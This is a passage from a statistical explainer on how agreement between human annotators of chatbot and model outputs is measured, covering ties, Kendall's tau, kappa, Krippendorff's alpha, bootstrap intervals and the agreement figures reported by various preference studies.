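| Tie-aware accuracy | (C + T₁₂)/N | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Tau-a is Kendall's original formula, with every pair kept in the denominator. Corsi and Urbano explain that it equals the average tau one would get by breaking all the ties at random. A random order for two tied responses matches the other annotator's order half the time, so tau-a in effect gives half credit for every tie, including ties that both annotators made. Identical rankings therefore score below 1 if they contain ties. If a fourth annotator gave the same ranking as Ben, the two would have five concordant pairs and one shared tie, and tau-a would be 5/6,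 or about 0.83.

Tau-b corrects for this by shrinking the denominator to the geometric mean of two counts: C + D + T₁, the number of pairs the second annotator put in a strict order, and C + D + T₂, the number for the first annotator. For Ben and his double, tau-b is 5/√(5 × 5) = 1. But tau-b reaches 1 only if both people tie the same pairs. Ana and Ben never contradict each other but get only 0.91, because Ben tied a pair that Ana ordered. According to *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022), a medical statistics paper, software often calculates tau-b, but tau-b has no easy interpretation in words.

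Gamma counts only the pairs that both annotators put in a strict order. It is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by their total. Gamma is therefore twice the share of agreement under the dropping rule, minus one, just as tau is twice the pairwise agreement minus one. For Ana and Chloe, gamma is 2 × 0.80 − 1 = 0.60.

Corsi and Urbano recommend the approach behind tau-a for measuring how accurately one ranking reproduces a reference ranking, and the approach behind tau-b when neither ranking is a reference. With two annotators, usually neither ranking is a reference, which favours tau-b if researchers want a correlation. However, readers can't convert tau-b into the share of matching response pairs without the separate counts.

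### An example in which ignoring ties rewards the wrong scorer

Deutsch and colleagues argue that the older formulas give too little credit for correctly recognising a tie. They study machine translation, and compare an automatic scorer with human scores rather than comparing two people. In their example, a human gives six translations the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, so six of the 15 pairs are tied.

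One automatic scorer gives the six translations scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1. It reproduces all six of the human's ties and reverses only the last two translations, so it is wrong about one of the 15 pairs. Another scorer gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. It agrees with the human on the nine pairs that the human ordered, but it also orders the six tied pairs, so it is wrong about six.

| Statistic | Scorer that reproduces the ties | Scorer that never ties |
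|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Tau-b | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Gamma | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Tie-aware accuracy | 0.93 | 0.60 |

Tau-a and gamma give a higher score to the scorer that never ties, and tau-b barely separates the two. Gamma gives the non-tying scorer 1.00, the same as a scorer that copied the human exactly. Tie-aware accuracy gives a clearly higher score to the scorer that reproduces the ties. Half credit does too, but by a smaller margin, 0.93 to 0.80.

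Whether the scorer with the ties is better depends on what the human ties mean. If the four translations scored 0 are equally good, then ranking them is a mistake. If the human simply couldn't see the differences between them, the ranking from the scorer that never ties doesn't contradict the human's judgment, and may even be correct. Deutsch and colleagues defend the first interpretation, arguing that a tie usually reflects equal quality because their human scores come from expert translators who mark specific errors. A tie between two chatbot answers is often weaker evidence of equal quality, particularly when annotators chose it after a quick reading and without instructions on when to use it.

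When matching ties count as agreement, two annotators can have respectable exact-match agreement simply because they both tie many pairs. Frequent ties also raise the agreement expected by chance. The researchers included an artificial scorer that ties every pair, and its accuracy on the English–German data was 0.534, because that is about how often the human scores were tied. The best real scorer, Metric-X, reached 0.605 after a procedure turned small differences in its scores into ties, which was necessary because Metric-X tied fewer than 1% of pairs by itself.

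### When everything is tied

If an annotator ties all the responses to a prompt, tau-b and gamma are undefined because their denominators are zero. The dropping rule also fails because it leaves no comparisons. It can fail even when neither annotator ties everything, if each pair of responses is tied by at least one of them. With only two responses per prompt, a single tie from either annotator is enough to make all three methods fail.

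Researchers commonly leave prompts with no tau-b value out of the average, which can distort comparisons. Deutsch and colleagues found that MaTESe, a scorer that ties many translations, had an average tau-b of 0.281, against 0.270 for Metric-X. But MaTESe's average covered only the 773 source passages on which its tau-b had a value, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 passages, Metric-X averaged 0.296, higher than MaTESe.

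They also showed that this could be exploited deliberately. They sorted Metric-X's finely graded scores into a few equal-width bins, so that translations with similar scores became tied. This made the scores less informative, but it also left many passages without a tau-b value. Those passages were dropped from the reported average correlation, which rose by a large margin.

Replacing the missing values with 0 would penalise a scorer for tying everything even when the human had also tied everything. Half credit and tie-aware accuracy have a value for every prompt with at least one response pair that both annotators judged. A study that uses tau-b or gamma can report how many prompts had no value and compare annotators or models only on prompts where all of them have a value.

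### Choosing a rule

With ties dropped, the agreement rate measures how often two annotators prefer the same response when both have a preference. This is reasonable for training data if the developer will discard the tied pairs anyway, since the rate then describes the pairs that the reward model learns from. But it is a poor measure of how well people agree about the responses in general, because the tied pairs tend to be the difficult ones.

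Suppose two annotators judge 100 response pairs, of which 60 are easy and 40 are close. If they must always choose, they agree on 54 of the easy pairs and 22 of the close ones, so agreement is 0.76. If ties are allowed and at least one annotator marks each close pair as a tie, dropping the ties leaves only the easy pairs, and agreement rises to 0.90. The annotators and responses haven't changed, but the figure now covers only the pairs on which agreement was always likely. A study that drops ties should at least state how many comparisons it dropped, since agreement of 0.90 on 60% of the data is a different result from 0.90 on 95%.

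Half credit makes sense if a tie lies midway between the two possible preferences. It fits leaderboards well, because methods for ranking models from comparisons often count a tie as half a win for each side. Zhao and colleagues used a rating system that does this for paintings. Half credit also seems a sensible default when the meaning of a tie is unclear, since it neither ignores one-sided ties nor counts them as full disagreements. However, it can give the same score to different patterns of agreement. Two annotators who match on half the pairs and choose opposite responses on the other half get 0.50, and so do two annotators when one always ties and the other never does.

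Exact matching is easiest to defend when "tie" is a real answer with a clear definition, such as "both responses are correct and complete", and when someone will act on it. A company might switch to a cheaper model if its answers tie with those of the expensive one. Without a shared definition, exact matching largely measures whether annotators have the same threshold for calling a tie. Among the painting experts, the share of pairs tied ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Two experts at those extremes could match on at most 74.3% of pairs, even if they never preferred opposite paintings. Their maximum would be 87% with half credit and 100% with ties dropped.

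Breaking ties by an arbitrary rule is harder to justify. Corsi and Urbano found that ordering tied search results by their identification numbers inflates the similarity between lists, because the tied documents end up in the same order in both. Something similar could happen when annotators drag responses into order. If everyone sees the same starting order and undecided annotators leave the responses where they were, their indecision will look like agreement. Shuffling the starting order separately for each annotator removes this systematic error but adds noise. A tie option would record the indecision directly.

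### Leaving out unranked pairs

Unlike a tie, an unranked pair shouldn't count for or against agreement, because there is no judgement to compare. Researchers usually count only the pairs that both annotators ordered or tied. Whether this biases the result depends on why the other pairs are missing. If the researchers assigned pairs to annotators at random, the remaining pairs are a fair sample. If annotators skipped the pairs they found difficult, leaving those pairs out raises measured agreement for the same reason that dropping ties does.

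With best-and-worst choices, the missing pair depends on the annotator's answers. Suppose Ana and Ben had picked only the best and worst from their original strict rankings, ABCD and ACBD. Both would pick A as best and D as worst, leaving out B and C, the only pair on which they differ. They would match on all five remaining pairs, so their agreement would be 1.00 instead of 0.83. Agreement can also fall. Chloe's original ranking was BADC, so she would pick B as best and C as worst. She and Ana would have four pairs in common and match on two, for an agreement of 0.50 instead of 0.67. Their original rankings agree on the two pairs left out, B and C, which Ana didn't order, and A and D, which Chloe didn't order.

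Counting pairs needs more care when annotators give only their top choice. Suppose Ana and Ben each pick a favourite from five responses. If they pick the same one, both have ranked it above the other four, so they agree on four pairs. If Ana picks A and Ben picks B, the only pair both have ordered is A and B, and they disagree on it. Each prompt therefore adds either four agreements or one disagreement. If they choose the same favourite on half the prompts, pooling the pairs gives an agreement of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.80. Averaging over prompts gives 0.50, which is the share of prompts on which they chose the same favourite. That share is easier to understand and harder to misread than the pooled figure, so there is little reason to convert top choices into pairs for this purpose.

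Treating the unranked pairs as ties would make things worse. When Ana picks A and Ben picks B, three of the ten pairs involve neither favourite and would count as shared ties, and six more would count as one-sided ties. Half credit for the one-sided ties would then give an agreement of (3 + 6 × ½)/10 = 0.60, even though Ana and Ben disagreed on the only pair they both ranked. Henzgen and Hüllermeier show that a list of the top few items can be represented by treating all lower positions as equal. That is safe with gamma, which ignores ties, but half credit and exact matching would count the missing data as agreement.

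A study can avoid most of these problems by separately reporting how many comparisons were concordant, discordant, tied by one annotator, tied by both, and missing a judgement from at least one of them. These counts fit on one line of a table and let readers calculate agreement under whichever rule suits their purpose.

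## How much of the agreement is chance, and how uncertain is the figure?

Two annotators who toss a coin for every response pair will agree on about half of them, so the chance level of agreement is 0.50. The same is true of full rankings, because two people who each order the responses at random have an even chance of ordering any given pair the same way. Adding more guessers doesn't change the average, because any two annotators still agree half the time. Other measures have different chance levels. For example, three people tossing coins match their own majority 75% of the time, because all three agree on a quarter of the response pairs and two of the three agree on the rest.

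Chance-corrected coefficients measure how much of the possible improvement over guessing the annotators achieved. If Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (Aₒ − Aₑ)/(1 − Aₑ).

Suppose annotators must choose one of two responses, and they choose the left one as often as the right one. Guessers would both pick left on a quarter of the pairs and both pick right on another quarter, so Aₑ is ½. If raw agreement is p, then

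kappa = (p − ½)/½ = 2p − 1.

Raw agreement of 0.7 to 0.8 is therefore a kappa of only 0.4 to 0.6, and a kappa of 0.7 to 0.8 requires raw agreement of 0.85 to 0.90. Conventional cut-offs such as 0.8 apply to chance-corrected agreement, though people sometimes compare raw agreement with them. Kendall's tau and the coefficient u follow the same formula when there are no ties, so they are already zero at the chance level and need no further correction.

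Kappa alone doesn't distinguish annotators who guess on many pairs from annotators who occasionally make mistakes on any pair. If two annotators see the same clear difference in half the response pairs and each toss a coin for the rest, their expected raw agreement is 0.75 and their kappa is 0.50, the share of clear pairs. They would get about the same figures if each independently picked the better response 85% of the time on every pair.

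The assumption of equal labels usually holds for preferences, as long as researchers randomise which response appears on the left. The experts in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* chose between two reports in random positions and couldn't call a tie. Their raw agreement was 71.4%, and 2 × 0.714 − 1 is 0.428, exactly the Fleiss' kappa in the paper. (The paper's share of unanimous pairs, 57.8%, would imply slightly higher values of 71.9% and 0.44, but the difference is too small to matter here.)

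### Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

The three common coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa is for two annotators and bases the estimate on how often each one picks each option. Suppose Ana and Ben judge 100 response pairs and agree on 70, with Ana picking the left response 60 times and Ben picking it 40 times. Two people guessing at those rates would both pick left on 24% of pairs and both pick right on another 24%, so chance agreement is 0.48. Cohen's kappa is then (0.70 − 0.48)/(1 − 0.48) = 0.42.

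Fleiss' kappa pools everyone's labels before calculating chance agreement. "Left" makes up 100 of the 200 labels, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.40. Ana and Ben's Cohen's kappa is slightly higher because their labelling habits differ, which is odd if the aim is to find out whether one annotator could replace another. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, prefers Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha for measuring reliability, because the reliability of a procedure shouldn't depend on which individuals carry it out. He also warns that "kappa" could mean Cohen's or Fleiss', so papers should name the one they used.

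Fleiss' kappa works for any number of annotators, as long as every item has the same number of labels. Its observed agreement is the pairwise agreement defined earlier.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. If Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, then

alpha = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ.

To calculate alpha, researchers choose a distance that sets how serious each kind of disagreement is. Nominal alpha uses a distance of 0 for identical labels and 1 for different ones, so it differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a correction for small samples, which gives Ana and Ben 0.403 instead of 0.400. Nominal alpha for two annotators isn't generally equivalent to Cohen's kappa, which is 0.42 in this example, although James describes them as equivalent.

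Alpha also allows missing judgements. It uses every item that has at least two labels and weights each item by its number of labels. A response pair with six annotators therefore counts twice as much as one with three, whereas it would count five times as much if researchers pooled every comparison between annotators. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) used alpha to measure agreement among ten physicians because some of their ratings were missing. But if annotators skip the pairs they find difficult, alpha will be too high for the same reason that raw agreement is.

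For ranks, the distance should depend on how far apart two positions are. Ordinal alpha counts the labels that lie between two positions, plus half of those at each end, and squares the result. In full rankings every position occurs equally often, so this distance is proportional to the squared difference in ranks, which Spearman's correlation also uses. If all prompts have the same number of responses, ordinal alpha approaches the mean Spearman correlation as the number of prompts grows. For one prompt, with Ana, Ben and Chloe's original rankings of ABCD, ACBD and BADC, alpha is 0.51 and the mean Spearman correlation is 0.47. The difference comes from alpha's small-sample correction.

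Nominal alpha for the same ranks is −0.02, slightly worse than chance, even though the three annotators order two thirds of the response pairs the same way. The nominal distance treats a disagreement between first and second place as equal to one between first and last. The annotators gave a response the same rank in only 2 of 12 comparisons, so by this measure they appear to agree very little.

| Coefficient | Number of annotators | Allows missing judgements | Suited to |
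|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two | No | Labels for response pairs |
| Fleiss' kappa | Any, but the same for every item | No | Labels for response pairs |
| Nominal alpha | Any | Yes | Labels for response pairs |
| Ordinal alpha | Any | Yes | Ranks or scores |

An alpha for rankings is hard to interpret without knowing which distance function the researchers used and what they counted as an item. In *Graph2Counsel* (Mandal, Arnaout and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians ranked each set of artificial counselling dialogues, and the reported alpha was 0.70. If that is an ordinal alpha on ranks, it is comparable to a mean Spearman correlation of 0.70. If it is a nominal alpha on untied response pairs, the clinicians ordered about 85% of pairs the same way.

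Pooling different kinds of item can also make alpha misleadingly high for scores. Artstein describes a study in which four annotators rated the coherence of a dialogue character's replies from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.786 overall, but only 0.097 for the off-topic replies, which made up about half the data. The annotators agreed that off-topic replies were generally less coherent than on-topic ones, but not on which off-topic replies were more coherent than others.

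The same could happen with chatbots if every model answers some prompts well and others badly. Annotators' scores may then agree closely overall even if the annotators rank the responses to any one prompt almost at random. Comparing each response only with others to the same prompt avoids this.

### Chance agreement when ties are allowed

A tie option gives annotators a third label, so guessers are less likely to match exactly. Suppose each annotator ties a share t of the response pairs and divides the rest equally between left and right. Two such guessers both tie with probability t², and both choose the same side with probability (1 − t)²/2. With exact matching, chance agreement is therefore

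Aₑ = t² + (1 − t)²/2.

If annotators tie 20% of pairs and choose each response equally often in the rest, chance agreement is 0.04 + 0.32 = 0.36. A raw agreement of 0.70 then gives a kappa of 0.34/0.64 = 0.53, compared with 0.40 when there are no ties.

If ties are dropped, raters choose between two labels, so chance agreement is 0.50 again. Half credit adds half of the cases where only one rater called a tie, which raises chance agreement to (1 + t²)/2. The table shows what a raw agreement of 0.70 becomes under each rule that keeps ties.

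| Share of ties | Chance, exact match | Corrected 0.70, exact match | Chance, half credit | Corrected 0.70, half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.82 | −0.67 |

When a tie marked by only one rater gets half credit, chance agreement is at least 0.50. The "tie-discounted accuracy" of 0.72 that Wang and colleagues reported for their Tülu evaluation therefore corresponds to at most 0.44 after correction for chance, and to less if ties were common. Researchers can make this correction with weighted kappa, which James describes as a version of Cohen's kappa for ordered labels. With linear weights, a tie is one step from either preference, so a tie marked by only one rater counts as half as much disagreement as two opposite preferences.

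In another 2026 study, *Autoregressive Mosaics* (Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke), two annotators compared 350 pairs of small pictures that language models had drawn by writing code. They agreed on 247 pairs, or 70.6%, and alpha was 0.60. The raw agreement is nearly the same as that of the experts who compared research reports, but the coefficient is well above their 0.43, largely because the number of options differed.

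The picture annotators could prefer either picture or answer "both valid" or "neither valid", and 121 of their 247 matches were on one of the last two answers. Solving the formula for chance agreement gives (0.706 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or about 0.26, which is close to the 0.25 expected if people chose among the four answers at random.

So the picture annotators did better relative to guessing, but this doesn't show that they were more careful. The experts had to choose a report even if both seemed equally good, while the picture annotators could agree that both pictures were fine. With a tie option, the experts might have agreed on ties in some cases where they had chosen almost at random. Correcting for chance makes the two figures more comparable, but it doesn't remove the effect of asking different questions.

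### When one label dominates

Kappa can be very low even when annotators almost always agree. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether chatbots apply a user's remembered preferences at the right times. Each item pairs a situation in which the preference should guide the answer with one in which it shouldn't. Two annotators checked 200 of these pairs and answered several questions about them.

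| What the annotators judged | Judgements by each annotator | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the preference should apply | 400 | 99.25% | 0.985 |
| Whether the request was natural and answerable | 400 | 97.75% | −0.010 |
| Whether the two situations made a controlled comparison | 200 | 99.50% | 0.000 |

For the last question, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199. An annotator who accepts everything will agree with one who accepts 99.5% of pairs on 99.5% of them, whichever pair the other rejects. Observed and chance agreement are therefore equal, and kappa is 0. The first question has almost the same raw agreement but a kappa close to 1, because the correct answer was "yes" for about half the situations and "no" for the rest.

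James calls this the "kappa paradox", but the zero is reasonable if it is read as a lack of evidence. The annotators disagreed about the only pair that was a possible exception, so we can't tell from these data whether they would recognise the same bad pairs. If the first annotator had also rejected that pair, kappa would have been 1, and it isn't much use at either value when it depends so heavily on a single judgement.

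Artstein gives an example in which a low kappa is clearly right. A text has over 19,000 words and symbols, of which about 200 belong to passages where a gene is renamed. If two annotators each mark 200 words and symbols but have none in common, they still agree on 98% of the text. They agree on none of the cases the project needs to find, and their kappa is about −0.01.

*Repair or Resample?* (2026) contains a milder case, in which three annotators categorized 536 failures of systems built from several language models. Pairwise agreement was 89.86%. With two equally common labels, that would give a kappa of 0.80, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.622. The observed agreement and Fleiss' kappa together imply chance agreement of about 0.73, so one category must have received at least 73% of the labels.

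Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently from kappa. If annotators give one of two labels to a share π of all items, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π). This is 0.50 when both labels are equally common, as for kappa. When one label dominates, it approaches 0, while the chance level for kappa approaches 1. The reasoning is that people guess on only some items, and that lopsided labels are a sign that they rarely guessed.

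For the 200 pairs in PairPref, AC1 is 0.995, while kappa is 0. But AC1 is also 0.98 for the two annotators who marked completely different gene passages, so it can give a high score to a useless annotation. When one label is rare, it is more informative to report how often each annotator used it and how often both used it on the same item. In the PairPref check of requests, for example, one annotator rejected three situations and the other rejected six, with none in common.

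Preferences rarely have this problem if the labels are "left" and "right" and the positions are random, and kappa, AC1 and nominal alpha are then all close to 2p − 1, where p is raw agreement. But researchers who compare two models may label each judgement with the model that won. Suppose model X wins 80% of judgements against model Y, and raw agreement is 0.75. The table shows three coefficients for the same judgements.

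| Labels and coefficient | Chance agreement | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right, Fleiss' kappa | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model X or model Y, Fleiss' kappa | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Model X or model Y, AC1 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

Annotators get credit for agreeing that X's answers are usually better if the labels are left and right. If the labels are the models, kappa treats that shared view as part of chance and measures mainly whether annotators agree about which prompts are exceptions. Left and right labels seem more suitable for training data, because a reward model should also learn what makes X's answers better. Using the models as labels is useful when a company already knows that X is better overall and wants to find the prompts on which Y does better.

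### Response pairs from one ranking are not independent

Any agreement figure is an estimate from a limited sample. Counting response pairs makes that sample look larger than it is, because the order of adjacent responses in a ranking determines the order of every other pair. Two random rankings of three responses agree on all three pairs one time in six, and disagree on all three equally often. If the pairs were independent, with even odds of agreement, each of these outcomes would occur one time in eight.

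More extreme results are therefore more common than the number of pairs suggests. For two random rankings of K responses, the variance of pairwise agreement is

(2K + 5)/(18K(K − 1)).

When two people rank nine responses at random, the share of the 36 pairs they order the same way has a standard deviation of 0.13, compared with 0.08 if the pairs were independent. The variance is about 2.6 times as large, so agreement over the 36 pairs varies as much as it would over about 14 independent ones. Two random rankings of nine responses reach an agreement of 0.75 or more 3.8% of the time. If the pairs were independent, the probability would be 0.2%. With four responses, random rankings match on at least five of the six pairs one time in six, so high agreement on a single short ranking is very weak evidence that two people agree more than they would by chance.

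The formula applies only to annotators who are guessing. With real annotators, agreement also varies because some prompts have an obvious best answer and others don't, which can make the true uncertainty even larger. Adding annotators creates further dependence, because if Ana and Ben match on an untied pair, and Ben and Chloe match on it too, then Ana and Chloe must also match.

### Confidence intervals from resampling prompts

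Researchers can account for this dependence without a formula by using a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary between samples by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data:

1. Draw prompts at random from the dataset, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. Some prompts will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the annotators' rankings for each prompt together.
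3. Recalculate agreement, including the chance level if the figure is a kappa or an alpha.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is a 95% confidence interval.

*Repair or Resample?* used this approach with 20,000 resamples of its 536 cases, keeping each case's three labels together. Its kappa was 0.622, with a 95% interval from 0.545 to 0.692, which is fairly wide for a study of that size. Lu and colleagues likewise resampled complete pairs of situations, because judgements about two versions of one item are unlikely to be independent.

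Researchers should resample whatever they originally sampled. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical text, selected sections of responses for several people to annotate, so it resampled sections to calculate intervals for agreement. For measures of how well automated methods performed, resampling sections gave narrower intervals than resampling whole responses, though the limits differed by at most 3 percentage points. Nedungadi and colleagues' 350 picture pairs came from 149 prompts, so an interval for their agreement should come from resampling prompts, not pairs.

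When each prompt has just one response pair and two annotators, the matches can be treated as independent, so the standard error of the agreement rate p is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n prompts. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way. At an agreement of 0.75, a margin of ±0.05 takes about 290 prompts and a margin of ±0.03 takes 800. The margin for kappa is twice as wide, because kappa is 2p − 1. With 290 prompts, a kappa of 0.50 would therefore have a 95% interval of about 0.40 to 0.60.

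Researchers comparing two groups of annotators on the same prompts should use the same resampled prompts for both. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) measures how alpha changes when a language model replaces one of the human annotators. Its method draws a set of items, calculates alpha on that set for the original group and each altered group, and repeats this, for example 300 times. A draw with many easy items raises alpha for every group, so this part of the variation largely cancels out in the difference between groups.

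### When the annotators need resampling too

Resampling the prompts estimates how much agreement would vary if the same annotators had judged other prompts. The intervals in the study of German clinical questions, for example, come from resampling 200 questions and are "conditional on the participating physician panel". Such intervals are sufficient if the same people will label the rest of the data. If a company plans to hire new annotators, or a paper makes a claim about people in general, the interval should also account for variation from sampling the annotators.

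Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe rank responses to 1,000 prompts, and average agreement is 0.83 for Ana and Ben, 0.67 for Ana and Chloe, and 0.50 for Ben and Chloe. The overall mean is 0.67, and resampling prompts would give a narrow interval around it. But if the researchers had hired only two of the three, they could have reported a figure as low as 0.50 or as high as 0.83, depending on which two, and more prompts would not reduce this uncertainty.

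The bootstrap can include the uncertainty from the choice of annotators by drawing annotators, as well as prompts, with replacement. The calculation must then skip comparisons between two copies of the same person, because they would always match. This works reasonably well with a large group, but not with three annotators, because one draw in nine picks the same person three times and leaves nothing to compare.

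A pool of 16 experts compared the research reports. The paper's 95% interval for their kappa, 0.412 to 0.444, is about as wide as resampling the 5,651 response pairs alone would produce, so it probably doesn't account for how much kappa would vary with a different 16 experts. For a small group, it is better to publish the agreement between each pair of annotators, so readers can see whether the average depends on one person.

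## What agreement do studies of model responses report?

Studies of people comparing model responses report raw agreement from 55% to 84%, with several figures in the low seventies. The figures vary partly because some responses are harder to compare than others and partly because researchers count ties differently. An agreement figure therefore means little unless the reader knows who judged, what they compared and how the researchers handled ties.

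### Summaries and early chatbots

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired labelers to compare short summaries of Reddit posts. On a subset of the comparisons, labelers preferred the same summary as the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The standard errors are 2 and 4 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

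Across the whole training set, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, in a setup that made agreement more likely. In earlier work, labelers had liked summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor, so the team wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and trained the labelers to agree with the researchers. It also dismissed the lowest performers and dropped ties, meaning comparisons in which either person was indifferent.

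Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues reported similar figures for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, although their labelers handled a much wider range of requests. The labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A second group, who produced no training data, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time.

The second group agreed more often than the first, even though only the first had passed a screening test. The gap is larger than the stated margins of error would explain, although those margins may be too narrow if the team treated response pairs from the same ranking as independent. The gap may exist because the two groups compared different responses. Most of the training comparisons used responses from models at a similar stage of development. The second group compared finished InstructGPT models with the older GPT-3, which people usually liked less,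 so its choices were probably easier.

Some later chatbot evaluations measured agreement by different methods and got similar results. Agreement was 0.72 with half credit in Wang and colleagues' evaluation of Tülu, 67.0% with leave-one-out in Lyu and colleagues' HREF, and nearly 80% in TaP.

### Research reports and rebuilt figures

Several recent studies ask experts to judge the output of deep-research systems, which search for sources and write long reports with citations. In the largest, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, three experts judged each of 5,651 report pairs, and any two agreed 71.4% of the time. The experts came from a pool of 16, all of whom had at least a master's degree.

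The pairs were hard to judge because human reviewers and a language model had filtered the reports before the experts saw them. They removed reports with obvious factual errors or muddled citations and kept only the two best for each question. The researchers used this filter because a reward model learns little from a choice between a strong report and an obviously weak one. Agreement would probably have been higher without it.

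Agreement was only 55.0% in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, where five freelance experts hired through Upwork ranked reports on computer science questions. Two experts ranked each set of three reports on the same question, with ties allowed, and the 200 sets yielded 600 report pairs. Each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes at an average pay of $31 an hour, so the rankings cost about $10,000 in wages. Costs like this help explain why expert studies are often small.

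The 55.0% agreement figure counts a pair as a disagreement when only one expert called it a tie. With three possible answers, chance agreement is at least one third, so the chance-corrected figure is at most 0.33, compared with a kappa of 0.43 for the experts who judged the 5,651 pairs. The gap between the two groups of experts is therefore smaller than it appears from the raw figures, but the tie rule doesn't explain all of it.

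The same paper lists the human agreement that other deep-research benchmarks have reported. OpenScholar (2024) has 68%, DeepResearch Bench (2025) has 68.4% and ResearchQA (2025) has 84%. DeepResearchGym (2025) has a Cohen's kappa of 0.87. If its annotators used two labels about equally often, that corresponds to raw agreement of 93 or 94%, far above the other three. The number of systems compared doesn't explain these differences, since OpenScholar and ResearchQA each compared three and DeepResearchGym compared seven.

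In *ReFigBench*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2026) had people compare PowerPoint slides made by coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. The agents had rebuilt diagrams from scientific papers as editable slides. Annotators saw the original diagram, two anonymous slides and a short description of the objects on each slide, then chose one slide or a tie. They made 4,270 judgements, but only 154 pairs had more than one annotator. On those pairs, annotators agreed 59.1% of the time (95% interval roughly 51% to 67%).

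Fan and colleagues don't state a rule for ties with their 59.1% agreement figure. The rule matters because annotators called a tie in 30% of their judgements. If a match meant choosing the same one of three answers, chance agreement would be about 0.34 and chance-corrected agreement about 0.38. If the researchers dropped ties, the corrected figure would be only 0.18. The first method seems more likely because 59.1% is 91 out of 154, but that could be a coincidence.

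### The figures side by side

The table marks a figure as comparable if it is the share of response pairs on which two people preferred the same response, with ties dropped or not allowed. A dash means the figure was reported without a tie rule.

| Study | Who compared what | Ties | Agreement | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other, short summaries | Dropped | 73% | Yes |
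| Stiennon and colleagues | Labelers with researchers, short summaries | Dropped | 77% | Yes |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Three of 16 experts per pair, 5,651 pairs of reports | Not allowed | 71.4% | Yes |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened labelers, chatbot responses | – | 72.6% | Unclear |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened labelers, chatbot responses | – | 77.3% | Unclear |
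| TaP | Annotators, responses to 300 prompts | Allowed | Nearly 80% | Unclear |
| OpenScholar | Experts, reports from three systems | – | 68% | Unclear |
| DeepResearch Bench | Experts, reports from four systems | – | 68.4% | Unclear |
| ResearchQA | Experts, reports from three systems | – | 84% | Unclear |
| Fan and colleagues | Annotators, 154 pairs of rebuilt diagrams | Allowed | 59.1% | Unclear |
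| *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* | Two of five experts per pair, 600 pairs of reports | Exact match | 55.0% | No, three possible answers |
| Nedungadi and colleagues | Two annotators, 350 pairs of pictures | Exact match | 70.6% | No, four possible answers |
| Wang and colleagues | Two of 18 annotators per example, about 120 examples | Half credit | 72% | No, half credit |
| Lyu and colleagues | Four judgements on each of 1,752 pairs | Allowed | 67.0% | No, leave-one-out |
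| DeepResearchGym | Experts, reports from seven systems | – | Kappa 0.87 | No, corrected for chance |

The rule for scoring ties could by itself change the order of these studies. With half credit for ties, the lowest raw figure, 55.0%, could rise above OpenScholar's 68%, so the table doesn't show that OpenScholar's experts were more consistent.

### How far apart the responses are

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, agreement rose by up to 18 points when the researchers kept only systems that differed clearly in quality.

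| Systems included | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|
| All six | 55.0% |
| The best two | 55.3% |
| The best three | 57.0% |
| One strong, one middling, one weak | 64.1% |
| The best and the worst | 73.1% |

The same five experts made all these judgements under the same instructions and tie rule. A researcher could have reported either 55% or 73% by choosing which two systems to include.

The true effect may be smaller. Each pair of the six systems was compared only about 40 times, so the figures for a pair have standard errors of 7 or 8 points. The researchers also used these experts' rankings to pick the strong and weak systems. A system is more likely to rank first or last if the experts happen to agree about it, so picking them this way would exaggerate the difference.

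OpenAI's summary project found a similar range. Its researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same model. They agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest, which were between a model's summary and one written by a person. Agreement reached about 95% when the researchers had discussed the comparisons with each other, but those judgments were no longer independent.

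The diagrams provide more detailed evidence, but it concerns agreement between a person and an automated judge, a language model that scored each slide out of 100. The next table shows how often a person preferred the higher-scoring slide, excluding comparisons that people judged to be ties.

| Gap between the judge's two scores | Number of human preferences | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|
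| Under 2 points | 306 | 46.7% |
| 2 to 5 points | 610 | 58.2% |
| 5 to 10 points | 816 | 70.2% |
| 10 points or more | 1,258 | 87.0% |

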